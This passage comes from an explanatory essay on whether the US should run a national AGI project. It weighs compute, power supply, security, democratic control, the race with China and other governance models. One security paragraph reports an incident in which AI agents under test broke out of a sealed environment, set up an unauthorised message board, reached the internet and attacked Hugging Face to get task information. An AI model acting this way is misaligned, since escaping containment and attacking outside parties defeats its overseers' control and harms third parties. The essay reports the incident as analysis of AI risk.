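Berg and Ho also tried a second method, which adds up the AI chips that American companies would probably own by the end of 2027 and leaves out the government's budget. Those chips would be equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100s and could perform 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29 operations, a figure between the two results. That is roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 in 2022, and 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote in July 2025.

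The first method now looks out of date. It assumes three years of spending that has not begun, so a project launched in 2027 would not finish buying its chips until about 2029. Its three-year budget of $732 billion is also almost exactly what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

The second method is still possible in theory, because the companies have kept buying chips. But the government would have to pool most of the country's AI chips for more than three months, and those chips are also used to serve customers. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might have to do without it until the training run ended.

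Advocates of pooling argue that rival labs divide the country's chips between them and repeat much of each other's work. Berg and Ho estimate that merging these resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computing. Computing for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would gain the country roughly a year. That is a large gain in a close race, but it comes only once. To keep that gain, the merged project would have to grow as fast as the separate companies would have, without competitors to push it.

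Pooling also means betting on one approach. Suppose five labs each have 20 units of computing power and each tries a different training method, and only one method works. The country ends up with a good model trained on 20 units. A merged project with 100 units might train a much better model, or it might use all 100 on a method that fails. Small experiments would reduce this risk, but they take time, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that extra chips don't remove the delay. They also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might well prompt a national project, could cut off the supply of chips.

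### What the government could add besides money

Electricity may be the most useful thing the government could provide. A single site with 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants half that size have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho suggest taking over gas-fired generators that companies already planned to install in 2027, which would cost about $8 billion. They also suggest using the Defense Production Act to have the project's orders filled first.

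That use of the Defense Production Act is plausible, since the act's definition of national defense includes energy. The claim that the act lets the government requisition electricity from existing plants goes too far, because Congress let the requisition authority lapse in 1953. The government might get a similar result by allocating electricity under Title I, or through the Federal Power Act, which lets the Department of Energy order plants to run in an emergency.

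The government can also put the project on federal land, share intelligence about foreign AI programmes, and protect companies from antitrust lawsuits when they work together. Perhaps most importantly, it can do things that would be crimes for a private company. Harris and Harris argue that no project can survive on defence alone and that intelligence agencies would have to operate against foreign spies and rival projects from the start.

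The government could provide most of this help without owning anything. For example, it could already speed up the power supply for an Anthropic data centre and ask for early access or a copy of the weights in return.

### Security against theft

Protection from spies is probably the best argument for a national project. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so much of its work leaked. If they are right, advances at American labs may also help China, and spending more on research without improving security could help it further.

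Physical security is another concern. A former special forces operator who inspected a large data centre thought an attack costing less than $30,000 could shut down the $2 billion site. The site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months. Another weakness is a small chip that monitors servers even when they are switched off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of these chips, so an attacker who compromised its products could reach a large share of the world's data centres.

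Government control does not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A merged project would also put the best methods of several labs in one place, where one spy could steal them all.

Stricter vetting might also exclude some of the best researchers. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese citizens. If the project excluded them, some might take their knowledge back to China. The government's clearance process is also so slow that Harris and Harris recommend private background checks instead.

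In an article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons on different grounds. The US military guards its warheads and designs them so nobody can set one off by accident or without permission, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. A national project could lock its model away like a warhead, but then banks and drug makers couldn't use it, and investors would lose the profits that Gladstone AI's design relies on to fund the project.

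Unlike a warhead, a superhuman AI could also try to escape. Guards and clearances, which are meant to stop people from getting in, would do little to prevent this. Gibbons cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, found a way onto the internet, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information for their task.

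On balance, the evidence supports much tighter government-backed security but doesn't show that the labs have to merge. Harris and Harris themselves write that the government could carry out many of their recommendations without a national project.

### Democratic control and concentrated power

Many people object to leaving a superhuman AI with a company because its chief executive would answer to investors, and voters could not remove him. Gibbons compares the executive's power with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A president at least has a mandate from voters, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. AI executives face no comparable limits when they decide to release a model.

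This is a good argument for public rules on what companies may release, but a weaker one for putting the system inside the government, because some of the limits on a president depend on people whom a superhuman AI could replace. Today, a president who wants to spy on his opponents needs analysts, some of whom might refuse or tell a reporter. If a model could do the analysts' work, he might need only a few loyal technicians.

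Harris and Harris want the country to prepare for an AGI project, but they warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Secrecy makes this harder to prevent, because few people can object if few know what the project is doing.

The proposals would borrow from the rules for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve any major decision, and overseers would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers' reports. Researchers who raised an alarm would get legal protection. If the model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to question it alone.

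Nuclear procedures fit AI only partly, as their proponents admit. An officer with a missile has roughly two decisions to make: where to aim and whether to fire. A person with a superhuman AI can ask it for almost anything, including things whose harm is hard to recognise. If an official asked for a plan to "improve public confidence" before an election, the people approving the request would have to judge whether it meant clearer leaflets or mass manipulation.

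Competition between companies now provides some protection. When Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's terms in February 2026, the department could turn to OpenAI, and a citizen who distrusts one company's model can check its answers with another's. A merged project would remove that protection. But if one company got far ahead of the rest, competition would not restrain it either, and the case for public control would be much stronger.

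### The race with China

The commission's case for a national project depends on the idea that the first country with AGI could gain a military lead that others never overcome. If so, even a small chance that China develops AGI first could justify a very expensive programme.

The evidence that China is running such a programme is weak. Harris and Harris cite an investment of 1 trillion yuan, announced in January 2025, as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence project. The state-owned Bank of China promised that financing to the whole AI industry, including robot makers, over five years, so it is not evidence of a secret laboratory.

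The original Manhattan Project is a warning that a programme started out of fear of a rival can outlast the reason for it. War on the Rocks reports that Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 telling President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb, and later called this his biggest regret. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a working weapon. The project continued anyway, and the United States used its bombs on Japan instead.

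A race could also provoke sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that major powers would try to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance. They would first spy on the rival's project, then hack it to spoil training runs, and might eventually attack power stations or bomb data centres. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It opposes a Manhattan Project partly because the project's huge computing site would be easy to see and attack.

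Harris and Harris agree that nobody could hide the project, because it would use so much electricity. Splitting it between several states would not help much, since attackers could target the links between the sites. But they conclude nearly the opposite, that the United States should slow China's work while protecting its own. They add that China would also have reason to sabotage a private company that came close to superintelligence.

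That last point is fair, but a government project would make the danger worse. Chinese leaders would have little doubt that a guarded federal site whose stated purpose was to beat them was about to build a weapon, while they might be unsure about a company selling office software.

The theory of mutual sabotage also has problems. Each side would need to know roughly how close the other was to a superhuman system, and progress often comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. A country might attack too early, over a harmless training run, or too late, after the weights had been copied elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may well discourage a giant project, but it does not reliably keep the peace.

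Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a different objection in *The Manhattan Trap*, that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating. They argue that a government would race only if it believed superintelligence was powerful enough to decide a war. But a system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to keep control.

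Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the United States, losing it is worth −100, and an agreement in which both countries hold back is worth 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any attempt to build the system carries a 5 percent risk that its makers lose control of it, which would be worth −1,000 to everyone. The table uses these invented numbers to give the average result for the United States.

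| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 60 | −145 |
| The United States races | 45 | −50 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too. It should race only if it expects China to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because both countries would prefer the agreement and each would break it only out of fear that the other would. If the risk of losing control falls to 1 percent, the payoff from racing alone rises from 45 to 89. The United States should then race whatever China does, and an agreement would be much harder to keep. With these numbers, this change happens when the risk falls below about 3.6 percent.

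Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a loss of control is, which nobody can measure, and whether either country could check that the other was keeping an agreement. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they interviewed took cooperation with China seriously, and that chips able to report how their owners use them are years away. Trump and Xi have since agreed that AI needs safety measures, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but their agreement falls well short of inspections.

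Advocates of a race can reply that a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down and make its system safe. That argument holds only if leaders use the time for that purpose. Harris and Harris would include a power to stop the project if its researchers could not control the system, but a president who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China might find that power very hard to use.

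### Alternatives to a single project

Outright nationalization would give the government the most control. One lab researcher privately urged the Harrises to recommend it before their 2024 report, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have officials study it as an option. But nationalization would be hard to carry out. Buying Anthropic alone, at its value on its first day of trading, would take about 13 years of a Manhattan-sized budget. At Google and Microsoft, AI research is so closely tied to the rest of the business that officials would struggle to decide what to buy. Most of the public ownership proposals that attracted attention in 2026 were for shares in AI companies, not full control.

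Soft nationalization would bring AI labs under state control gradually. Officials might start by asking for reports on large training runs, then place staff inside the labs, vet their customers, approve new models before release, and eventually appoint directors to their boards. The argument for expecting this is that each step is far easier than a takeover and may be enough to address officials' concerns at the time. For example, a government that can see a model early and block its sale may see no need to own it.

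Events in 2026 fit this prediction better than Aschenbrenner's, although his deadline has not passed. The government arranged to test models before release, temporarily cut off foreign access to two of them, and used a procurement law against a supplier that refused its terms. In the September accord, AI companies agreed to create internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. iDNES.cz reports that they also want an independent committee to start checking compliance by 31 January 2027.

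Small steps are easier to reverse than a merger, as the end of the Fable 5 controls showed, but they can add up to extensive control without Congress ever voting on the whole. Some lawmakers have begun to set limits. A Senate defense panel wants to restrict the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and to require an oversight board and regular briefings, according to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

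*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes instead that private companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world, including rivals such as China, be able to buy shares in them. In one version, a single country could hold up to about 20 percent. The US government could still set safety rules and block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. In effect, it would give up in advance some of its possible claims to use the system first.

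He argues that this would be fairer than an American project, which would leave out about 96 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share in a national project and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He puts the figure for share ownership worldwide at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

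Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and they differ little given how rough the estimates are. Many poor people would have no say under either arrangement. He makes a stronger political argument that a foreign government that owns part of the company has less reason to sabotage it, and that wealthy American shareholders would resist a seizure.

The promise not to nationalize is the weak point, because one Congress generally can't stop a later one from changing the law. Bostrom suggests deterring a seizure, for example by putting some of the company's data centres in other countries. That would make the weights harder to protect from spies and could conflict with US export controls. A government that believed a superhuman AI would decide the next war might also accept almost any consequences to control it.

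The Sanders-Casar bill would try to prevent anyone from having such a system by permanently banning superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. The bill is unlikely to become law soon, because Trump has resisted much milder rules and the Democratic majorities that take office in January are too small to override his veto without Republican votes.
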